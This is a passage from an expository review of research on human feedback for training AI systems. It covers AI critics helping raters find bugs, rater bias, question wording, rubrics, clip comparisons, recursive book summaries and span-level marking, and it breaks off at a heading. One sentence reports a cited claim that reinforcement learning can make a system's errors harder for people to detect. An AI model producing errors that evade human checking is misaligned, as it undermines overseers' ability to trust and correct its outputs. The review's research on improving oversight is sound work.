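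To get reliable references, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them. Other contractors then reviewed the code, with or without a draft review from CriticGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than reviewers working without it.

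CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews had more false alarms than those written without help, but fewer than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments, but added new ones less often. This makes sense, since rejecting a false comment is easier than finding a bug from scratch.

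A critic that makes more comments catches more real bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by generating several reviews and giving each one a bonus for every passage it quoted, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. The critique may also have persuaded some raters. Still, the critic can at least direct a second rater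 to labels that need another look.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would give better training data, but they did not train a system on labels from assisted raters. They also noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases. An error that the critic leads every rater to make would not cancel out over thousands of labels, as raters' random mistakes partly do.

The code samples were also short, and the study excluded bugs spread over many lines or files, so it offers little evidence about errors that span several passages.

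### When the help is wrong

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on cases the model got wrong. Showing raters two model outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this problem. However, the full explanations also did the most to stop raters from disregarding the model when they should have relied on it, so hiding the reasoning has a drawback too.

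In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI scores of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the scores. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

These rates imply many false alarms when the AI is usually right. Suppose 10 of its 100 scores are wrong. The experts would object to about four of the 10 wrong scores and nine of the 90 correct ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. Automatically reversing every disputed score would make the data worse.

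The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that an AI score was wrong. This keeps bad advice out of the labels, but also some good advice. If the researchers had recorded only the final ratings, they could not have told whether an expert had missed an error or had noticed it and left the rating unchanged.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI suggestions in tables of emissions, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how annotators treated the next seven. Requiring corrections was associated with slightly higher annotator accuracy (68% against 66%).

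None of these three experiments trained a reward model on preference labels. But they suggest that developers should test critiques on cases where the critic is wrong, because an average over all cases can hide the harm done by wrong critiques.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Instructions can change labels even when raters see the same material on screen. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using excerpts from a delivery game like the one Knox and colleagues had used. They tried to make people's choices follow either partial return (the points earned in an excerpt) or regret (the shortfall from the best decisions).

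In the first experiment, the screen displayed the partial return or regret of each excerpt. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In a follow-up, others had the same training but then judged a new game about a spaceship. A further experiment changed only the wording:

- Control group: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Aimed at partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
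- Aimed at regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers then learned a reward function from each set of choices and checked how often it led to nearly perfect play.

| Change | Target | People (changed task / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward work better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
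| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it did worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

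Training had a much clearer effect than wording, but the effect may not last when the task changes, perhaps because calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching regret as an intuition instead. In the new game, people with no special training already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return, so it may be easier to choose a model that matches how people already judge than to train them to follow a different one.

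Raters who follow instructions closely don't necessarily produce a better reward function. After people were trained in partial return, their choices fitted the partial-return preference model better, but the reward function learned from those choices led to worse play. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a single reward function from partial-return preferences.

A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path would leave them, but the choices moved significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual raters could account for some of the smaller effects.

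These were paths on a grid, but the wording poses a similar problem for excerpts of text. If raters compare the openings of two reports, "Which passage is better?" could mean which is better written or which is likely to lead to the better report. Raters might prefer a short, polished introduction under the first interpretation and a dull but careful one under the second.

### Scoring by criterion

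A rater using a rubric reads the whole output and scores qualities such as accuracy, clarity and completeness separately, instead of scoring each passage. Unlike a sentence label, a rubric can include coherence or missing content as a criterion.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) found that people recovered the order of quality among outputs much better by comparing them than by scoring them with expert-written rubrics. The study used outputs constructed with a known order. The order from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, against 0.150 for the order from rubrics. Rubric judgements also took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes against 1.92 for comparisons.

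The gap was much narrower on win rate, with comparisons at 0.669 and rubrics at 0.542. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the win rate, removing it would leave about 0.56, close to the rubrics' 0.542. But longer outputs may have been better because they contained more, in which case raters were right to prefer them.

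How well a rubric works depends on its wording, and these results cover only the rubrics in that study. Gehrmann points out that even a familiar criterion such as "hallucination rate" has many definitions. If a rubric leaves such a term vague, raters have to make the same unclear judgement several times. A good rubric can still help with credit assignment because it shows which quality was at fault, though it doesn't show where in the text the problem occurred.

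### Time, expertise and sources

In the 2022 study of summaries, raters spent about one more minute working for each extra flaw they reported. This doesn't mean that another minute would reveal another flaw, because summaries with more flaws also take longer to write up. To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would have to randomly assign raters different time limits.

Even 50 minutes may not be enough for a rater who lacks the background. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to how few comments the contractors made, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A list of possible faults helps with the first problem but less with the second, because a rater who doesn't know the library can't easily tell a real bug from an invented one.

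According to Gehrmann, existing metrics and reward models often do better than non-expert raters, and only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. He adds that experts on long texts are notoriously hard to hire. He also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a system's errors harder for people to detect.

When expert time is scarce, ranking several responses at once can yield more labels from the same reading. According to Shi, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt when labelling data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine implies 36 pairwise preferences. These preferences are not independent, because misreading one response can affect eight of them. The developers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together to reduce overfitting. The method suits short answers better than long reports, since a rater would have to keep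 up to nine reports in mind.

Raters need a source to check facts, even with a better interface and more time. If one response gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the other gives 1937, DxHF can place the two claims side by side, and the rater will notice the conflict at once, but the rater still has to look up which year is right.

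## Training experiments in which raters compared only short excerpts

Most of the experiments on raters did not involve training a system on the labels. Christiano and colleagues did train on them in 2017, and their raters never saw a complete run. The agents practised simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and raters compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. The average comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which required 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

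On the robot tasks, agents trained on these labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed, although the agents learned a good deal in most of them. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour. Nobody had a reward formula for this task, but a clip is probably long enough to show most of a backflip.

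### Clips against single frames

To test the value of clips, Christiano and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with single frames instead. They used 700 labels from a simulated rater that always chose the option with more true reward. Performance was much worse with single frames, and they concluded that matching the results from clips would take many more comparisons.

In these experiments, longer clips were also more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. This fits the theory that a longer excerpt makes each label more useful, while shorter excerpts yield more labels from the same footage.

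The researchers chose a clip length based on how long raters took to compare clips. With very short clips, raters spent a while working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, each extra second of video added about the same amount of rating time. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true.

The same rule could lead to much longer excerpts for text, which depends more on what came before. A rater who needs 3,000 words of earlier text to understand an excerpt reads for 12 minutes before reaching it. Judging 600 words instead of 300 then increases the total time by only about a minute, or 9%.

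Earlier experiments by Riad Akrour and colleagues, published in 2012 and 2014, asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times as much human time, so each short comparison took less than a tenth as long. The projects also used different tasks and learning methods, so these figures don't show how much the agent learned from each comparison.

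### Allowing for slips

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random one time in ten changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(rater chooses A) = 0.9 × P(A preferred to B) + 0.05

The 0.05 accounts for random answers, half of which pick A. It keeps the probability of picking A between 5% and 95%, however wide the gap in scores. This allowance for random answers matters more for longer clips, because rewards add up over a clip and the gaps can be wider.

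Suppose the reward model scores clip A 10 points above clip B, and the rater picks B. The plain formula gives this choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The loss is 10, and the gradient narrowing the score gap is close to its maximum of 1. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the loss is 3.0 and the gradient is about 0.0008, so the label has almost no effect. This protects the reward model from raters' slips, but a correct label has just as little effect when the reward model has scored the wrong clip far higher. The 10% figure was an assumption, and none of the paper's ablations varied it.

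### What raters can tell from a clip

Raters were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. Raters for the Atari games first played each game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what the game is about.

In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, although the game gives points only for passing it. The agent did better when trained on their labels than on the game's points, so it can help when raters consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends.

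In Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level, while agents trained on a simulated rater's labels eventually performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found short clips of Qbert confusing. The human result comes from a single training run, so chance may also have contributed.

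### Clips that look alike

A clip can be clear and still be hard to compare with another. If two robots run at 5.0 and 5.2 metres per second, they are 30 centimetres apart after 1.5 seconds and 3 metres apart after 15.

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) acted as raters, choosing between 1.5-second clips, and compared their choices with the true reward. The closer the two clips were in reward, the less often their choices matched it. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this, but the problem is made worse by the common practice of training several reward models and asking raters about the pairs on which the models disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did. Under simplifying assumptions, Mu and colleagues proved that disagreement rises as the two clips get closer in reward. The pairs that look most informative are therefore often the ones raters are most likely to get wrong. Christiano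 and colleagues had already noticed that choosing pairs by disagreement made results worse in some tasks.

To make pairs easier to tell apart, Mu and colleagues trained the agent to behave in varied ways before collecting any labels, then favoured pairs of clips from behaviours with different expected rewards. They tested this with a simulated rater that guessed whenever the rewards in a pair differed by less than 30% of the recent average. The share of pairs it could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% in one running task and from 24% to 46% in another, but by only two or three percentage points in two tasks with a four-legged robot. A rater who can tell a third of pairs apart and guesses on the rest will be right about two-thirds of the time.

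Agents trained with the new method outperformed those trained with existing methods on most tasks. However, the simulated rater guessed according to the rewards of the whole runs, so the shares don't measure how alike the clips themselves looked. The clips also had a fixed length, so it's unclear whether longer ones would have solved the problem.

### Quality and the stage of the task

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) compared labels on complete runs with labels on segments. The labels were quality grades, not human preferences. The researchers used a formula to measure how fast the robot's hand moved and sorted the results into four grades. They trained the robot to imitate successful runs, with the grade as an extra input, and then ran it with the top grade as that input. They added the successful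 attempts to the data, regraded everything and retrained the robot.

One version gave every step in a run the grade of the complete run. Another gave each step a grade for the 17-step window around it, which covers just under a second of movement. A third version used both grades. The table shows the results after ten rounds of training on two simulated tasks: Square, which uses one robot arm, and Transport, which uses two.

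| Grades used | Success on Square | Hand movement per step on Square | Success on Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run | 84.3% | 6.08 mm | 13.3% |
| Segment | 48.0% | 4.80 mm | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 5.07 mm | 4.0% |

Segment grades led to fewer successes on both tasks. On Square, they even led to slower movement, although speed was what they measured.

Kang and colleagues explain that a segment's score reflects the stage of the task as well as the quality of the work. Approaching an object and inserting it call for different movements, so a fast segment may come from an easier stage. To correct for this, they graded each segment only against others from the same tenth of a run, but concluded that stage still influenced the scores as much as quality did. The correction may have been too crude, since two robots can be at different stages when each is 60% of the way through its run.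 A robot can also improve its score for a segment without getting closer to finishing.

Each figure comes from one training run. When the researchers trained other methods on Square three times each, success rates typically varied by 3 to 10 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. The 10-point gap on Transport is less certain. It is also unclear how far the result applies to human raters. A person watching a robot insert a part might allow for the work being slow, while the formula only measures speed.

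If raters compare the introduction of one report with the methods section of another, they may choose the introduction because introductions are easier to read. A reward model trained on such labels might learn to prefer introductory prose everywhere. *STAIR (2025)* addresses the equivalent problem, which it calls stage misalignment, in human preferences between clips of robots. In one test, the researchers watched pairs of two-second clips and recorded whether both came from the same stage of the task.

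### Video segments that line up

Segments are easier to match by stage when two outputs follow the same course. The usual method for comparing AI-generated videos is to generate two unrelated ones from the same prompt, but annotators tend to prefer the one with less movement, because slow videos have fewer visible faults. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) instead partly covered a real video with random noise and had the model restore it twice. The two results had similar movements but differed in detail, so annotators could compare them segment by segment, for example one second at a time.

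In over 60% of video pairs, each video won at least one segment. A single label per pair would have credited the winner for the segments it lost. But some of these mixed results may be noise, since an annotator who tossed a coin for each of five segments would produce a mixed result 94% of the time.

The researchers trained the video model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. Segment labels produced much better movement than the usual method with a third as much labelled data, and about the same visual quality, fidelity to the prompt and consistency over time. Using segment labels might have made consistency worse, since it depends on how the segments fit together.

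The unit of judgement may not explain all of the improvement, because the pairs of videos were different too. An intermediate version, which used matched videos with one label per pair, kept the movement but tended to produce lower visual quality and weaker fidelity to the prompt than the usual method. Segment labels therefore seem to have made up for the quality and fidelity lost with matched videos.

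Two answers to the same question rarely have passages that correspond closely enough to compare. A developer could create matching passages by having a system write one paragraph of a report in two ways and leaving the rest unchanged. A rater could then read the report once and compare the two paragraphs in context.

### Summarising a book in parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used comparisons of short texts to train versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise books. The books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and a person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

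The researchers used software to split each book into passages, at chapter ends and other natural breaks where possible. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

| Level | Summaries per book | What the rater reads | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | 192 tokens |
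| 2 | A few | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | Usually 1 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens |

At every level, the rater also sees summaries of earlier parts of the book. The rater compares two summaries of the same input on coverage, accuracy, coherence and how well each uses its length. Above level 0, raters don't consult the book, so a rater at level 1 has to treat any error in a level-0 summary as fact.

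The researchers first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, then trained it by RLHF on comparisons of its own summaries. To prepare a higher-level task, they ran their best existing model on all the tasks below it. They began with passages from the opening of each book, then added the first level-1 summary, and later moved on to the whole book.

Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed between levels. This made credit assignment simple, but it meant that training did not reward the system for keeping details that mattered only later. For example, if a detail in chapter 2 of a mystery turns out in chapter 30 to identify the murderer, a passage summary that kept the detail would receive no extra reward.

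Comparing summaries of short passages instead of whole books saved raters a lot of time. A rater took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Raters usually compared three summaries of the same passage in all possible pairs, which reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The researchers estimated that the time needed for 100,000 examples and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 complete books.

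### How good the full-book summaries were

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but they were significantly better on average.

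Full-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues expected this, because errors from every level end up in the final summary. If an important detail has an 80% chance of surviving each level, it has only a 41% chance of surviving all four. A system can therefore do fairly well on every task that raters see and still produce a poor summary of the book.

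More labels from the higher levels did not help. A model trained only on the first level-1 summary and the passages below it did about as well as one trained on whole books, and a later model trained on whole books was worse. The researchers were not sure why and could not rule out a bug. One possible reason is that labels at higher levels were noisier, because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

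### Errors that the researchers trace to the division

In the clearest example, a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

Important information can also be spread too thinly for any passage summary to include it. A novel may build love or resentment through small details, each too minor to mention, until the feeling becomes a main theme. Even if every passage summary is sensible, the summary of the book will omit that theme.

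The full-book summaries often read like lists of events. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues thought more reinforcement learning at the top level might in theory fix this, but they found training at higher levels difficult. Dividing the book may therefore have contributed less to this fault than to the other two.

The division limited the context raters saw as well as the unit they judged, and the limited context may have caused much of the damage. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, with the lower-level summaries as an aid. Raters could then have checked the original text when the lower-level summaries were confusing or contradictory. The researchers didn't do this because their models couldn't process enough text and it would have made the raters' task and the software more complicated.

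The researchers also thought in hindsight that the passages should have been shorter. Their reward model worked less well on passages than an earlier one had on summaries of short Reddit posts. Shorter passages would have been easier to judge but would have given the model even less context for a phrase like the request for the heroine's hand.

There is little direct evidence on passages from long texts. In the later stages of the book project, raters compared summaries of whole books, but they judged them against the lower-level summaries, not the books. The researchers did not train a second system with raters who had read the complete books, which they thought would probably be infeasible. A direct test would use the same long outputs and the same number of rater hours to train two reward models, one on passages and one on whole outputs. People would then judge complete outputs from the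 two resulting systems, so that any faults between passages would count.

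## Training experiments in which raters marked parts of an output

A rater can also read a complete output and mark the parts that are wrong. Each label applies to a short stretch of text, but the rater has seen everything around it, an arrangement the translation studies supported. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared a question-answering system trained on such labels with one trained on preferences between whole answers. They called their method Fine-Grained RLHF.

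### Three types of error at three sizes

The questions had more than one defensible answer. One was when the French joined the American Revolution, which could be 1775, when France began secretly shipping supplies, or 1778, when it signed a treaty of alliance. The system received each question with Wikipedia passages and had to write an answer that covered the possibilities. These answers were short, and the reference answers people wrote averaged about 65 words.

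Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model from 2019, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 2,800 more questions, and raters marked the errors in one answer per question. The researchers chose 15 raters on Mechanical Turk from about 70 submissions to a qualification test.

| Type of error | What the rater marked | Unit of reward | Data for the reward model |
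|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Span in the answer | Sub-sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 7,379 sub-sentences with an error, 8,059 without |
| False or unverifiable facts | Span in the answer | Sentence | 1,600 sentences with an error, 3,411 without |
| Missing information | Passage sentences that the answer should have used | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs of answers |

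A whole sub-sentence or sentence counted as faulty if a mark overlapped any part of it. The researchers ignored marks of fewer than five words when training the relevance model, because they thought most of these came from overly strict raters.

This scheme covers omissions and repetition, which labels on isolated sentences miss. Raters recorded an omission by marking text in the source, since there was nothing to mark in the answer. For repetition, they marked the second occurrence and entered the earlier text it repeated, so the label linked two passages. However, only about 1% of the errors were incoherence, another error that can span passages, so the experiment barely tested it.

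### Adding up the rewards

Each type of error had its own reward model. The first two models gave every sub-sentence or sentence a score of +1 if they predicted no error and −1 if they predicted one. Both processed the whole answer before scoring its parts, much as the raters had read it first. The third model gave one score to the whole answer.

During training, the reward for each token was

w₁ × relevance score + w₂ × factual score + w₃ × completeness score − β × log(P_now / P_start)

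Each score is zero except at the last token of the unit it applies to. P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models give the token, so the last term penalises drift from the starting model. The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The answer's first sentence wrongly says it takes longer, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. If neither sentence contains a comma and the reward models score both correctly, the first earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus the completeness reward. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single score.

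Under this formula, every extra sentence that is relevant and true receives a reward of at least 0.8, which favours long answers. The relevance model limited their length. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers became about 76% longer and contained much text copied from the passages. Without the factual model, the system tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and invent facts.

When raters give separate labels, the developer also has to choose the weights of the reward models. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third, and the share of sentences that the factual model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. Raters who compare whole answers make this trade-off themselves each time they choose.

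### Fewer errors and more complete answers

For the ordinary preference condition, the same raters compared all six pairs of the four answers to each question. After dropping ties, the researchers had 14,981 choices to train one reward model.

Raters then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer factual errors than ordinary preference training, and less text that was irrelevant, repeated or incoherent. Compared with the starting model, preference training had reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text. Raters also compared the answers for completeness. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF on 19.5% of questions (39) and preference training on 9.5% (19), with 71% tied. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

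Automatic scores on all 948 test questions showed a similar pattern:

| System | Sub-sentences judged free of relevance errors | Sentences judged factually sound | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Ordinary preference training | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores are biased towards the fine-grained system because they came from the same three reward models used to train it. The human error counts are also biased towards it, though less strongly, because raters counted the types of error that Fine-Grained RLHF had trained the system to avoid, using the same definitions. The preference-trained system had learned from choices that could also reflect other qualities.

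A developer who mainly wants fewer factual errors still has good reason to collect marks, but these measures do not show whether people prefer the resulting answers overall.

Besides the raters' labels, the two systems differed in their reward models. One had three that scored parts of an answer, and the other had one that scored the whole. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues changed only where the reward arrived. They trained GPT-2, an earlier language model, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a reward for the complete output, and the other received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused.

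The sentence rewards add up to the whole-output reward, apart from a constant, so this version avoids the problem of scoring sentences in isolation. It reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for whole-output rewards, and the text was slightly more natural by an automatic measure. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, and the researchers tuned the two versions separately, with a weaker penalty for drift in the sentence version. Still, the result suggests that finer rewards can help even without finer human labels. Researchers have also studied this possibility with the steps of mathematical solutions.

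### What the accuracy of the reward models can show

The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, and the ordinary preference model did so in 57.2%. Wu and colleagues took this as support for their view that judging a long answer overall is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one specific fault. They may be right, but both models score whole answers, so the gap is not evidence about the effect of unit size.

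One model predicts which answer leaves out less, and the other predicts which answer a rater prefers after considering every kind of error. Raters made the overall choices, but software constructed the completeness pairs. It matched each part of the rater's corrected answer to a sentence in the passages, did the same for four new model-generated answers, and paired the new answers according to how well they covered the sentences matched to the corrected answer. Labels from a formula are more consistent than people's choices, which makes them easier to predict.

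The models that scored smaller units were 69.6% accurate for relevance and 77.8% for facts. These figures are hard to compare with the other two, since a model that always answered "no error" would be right on about 52% of the training labels for relevance and 68% of those for facts. The factual model improved on guessing by about 10 percentage points and the completeness model by about 21.

A more accurate reward model may not produce a better system. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models of the same type on the same data to different levels of accuracy. The systems that scored best had learned from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. However, the study measured success with three other reward models, whose accuracies match, to the decimal point, those reported in the earlier study. These models are wrong on between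 two and three items in ten, so the best-scoring systems may partly have learned to produce outputs that these models overrate. The study had no human ratings, so its finding is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but weak evidence that less accuracy is better.

### Marking longer answers and rewriting them

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model rewrite the parts that raters had marked as disliked, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

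The researchers took reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them, such as a request for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote two answers to each question. Four raters marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer.

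The raters marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer across 277 answers. They highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 marks, or 79 words per mark, which is longer than a whole reference answer in the earlier study. These labels are finer than a choice between two answers, but many cover something closer to a paragraph than a phrase.

Llama then rewrote its own answer one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end. If a rater disliked three passages, this produced four versions and three training pairs. Each pair consisted of two consecutive versions, and the later one counted as better. The researchers trained Llama directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

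No rater checked whether the later version was better. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose. The finished revision may not be an improvement either. In their example about a nacho restaurant, Llama replaced a sentence about the customer wanting more toppings with two longer sentences on why toppings matter.

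People then made 263 comparisons of answers from seven versions of the system, using 40 new questions. The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo scores. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of about 174 points corresponds to a gap of 1 between reward scores. An automatic judge also made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the top model | Elo, automatic judge |
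|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | None | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
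| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | Top model | 1629 |

The 169-point lead of stepwise edits over ordinary pairs means people would prefer the stepwise system's answer about 73% of the time, though the interval is wide, from 51% to 81%. The 22-point lead over full rewrites corresponds to a 53% preference and could easily be due to chance.

### Possible causes of the gain

The number of pairs explains little of the gain. Stepwise edits supplied 1,303 pairs, but training on a random sample of 277 worked almost as well as training on all of them. The ordinary pairs may have been at a disadvantage. CH-Wang and colleagues state that this condition also had 277 pairs, but if raters always marked answers two at a time, 277 answers would provide only about 139 choices. Both numbers are very small for ordinary preference training. The fine-grained study had almost 15,000 choices between much shorter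 answers.

It is also unclear whether smaller differences within a training pair help. Full rewrites and stepwise edits use the same marks, but a full rewrite changes every disliked passage at once. With 277 pairs each, people scored full rewrites slightly lower than stepwise edits (1612 against 1620), but the automatic judge scored them slightly higher (1617 against 1602).

Better answers probably explain much of the gain. An ordinary pair contains two answers that the model would have written anyway, and each may be better in some places and worse in others. A full rewrite tries to fix everything the rater disliked, so the difference within the pair is clearer. Training the model to imitate the rewrites had no benefit, which suggests that training needed the worse version alongside the better one. Length may also have contributed, because judges may favour longer answers. The rewriting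 prompt asked Llama to keep roughly to the original length, but the answer in the nacho example got longer.

The human marks could have improved the rewrites by showing Llama what to fix. But the experiment had no condition in which Llama revised its answers without marks, or with only the rater's overall comments, so it didn't measure how much the marks helped. The gain could come mostly from training a model to prefer its second drafts.

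The other preference conditions also included a training step that the ordinary pairs lacked, in which the model first learned to imitate the final rewrites. That step alone left the score almost unchanged, at 1377 against 1383 for the original Llama, but it could still have prepared the model to learn more from the pairs that followed. The training formula also differed, because the researchers tried four in each condition and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They used direct preference optimisation for ordinary pairs and, for the rest, a variant suited to pairs in which one answer is a revision of the other.

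The results for first edits show that the location of edits matters. There were as many first-edit pairs as sampled stepwise pairs, and each also changed one passage, but it was always the first passage the rater disliked. The model trained on first edits scored 95 points lower with people and 167 lower with the automatic judge. A model may learn more from edits throughout an answer than from edits near its beginning. Alternatively, the sampled pairs may have helped because many compared two versions that Llama had already improved.

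CH-Wang and colleagues infer from the sampled result that one mark per answer could be enough. But the sampled edits came from answers that raters had marked in full, and many followed earlier repairs to the same answer. First edits are closer to what a developer would get by asking for one mark per answer, though a rater asked for only one might mark the worst passage instead of the first.

### The time it takes to mark and to compare

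In both studies, the researchers argue that marking takes little more work than comparing. Wu and colleagues report that raters spent about six minutes per question on either task, either marking and correcting one answer or comparing four answers in six pairs. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer. At that rate, labelling 2,850 questions either way would take about 285 hours.

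The two tasks also produced similar numbers of labels. Per question, the comparisons yielded about five usable choices, and the marking yielded about five sub-sentence labels, two sentence labels and a corrected answer. Raters in both conditions could see a human-written reference answer. Without it, they might have needed longer to notice what was missing.

In the rewriting study, raters took an average of 455 seconds to mark two answers and choose between them, and 419 seconds to choose without marking. The 36-second difference is surprisingly small, because raters made about ten marks per pair and ticked almost four reasons for each. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing between long answers already requires raters to work out what they like and dislike. If so, recording those reasons may have replaced some of the deliberation they would otherwise have done at the end.

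The researchers weigh this extra time against the rise in Elo from 1612 to 1634, but full rewrites require the same marks, so the relevant baseline is the 1465 for ordinary pairs. They also calculate that marking is more than nine times faster per training pair, but caution that different kinds of pairs may not be equally useful. The small benefit of going from 277 to 1,303 stepwise pairs supports that caution.

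Marking probably added so little time, proportionately, because raters already needed several minutes to read two long answers. It would add proportionately more on short answers, which take less time to read. A developer could save time by having raters read and mark one answer instead of two, but the researchers did not test this, and raters who don't have to choose between answers may read less carefully.

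### Noise or incomplete marking

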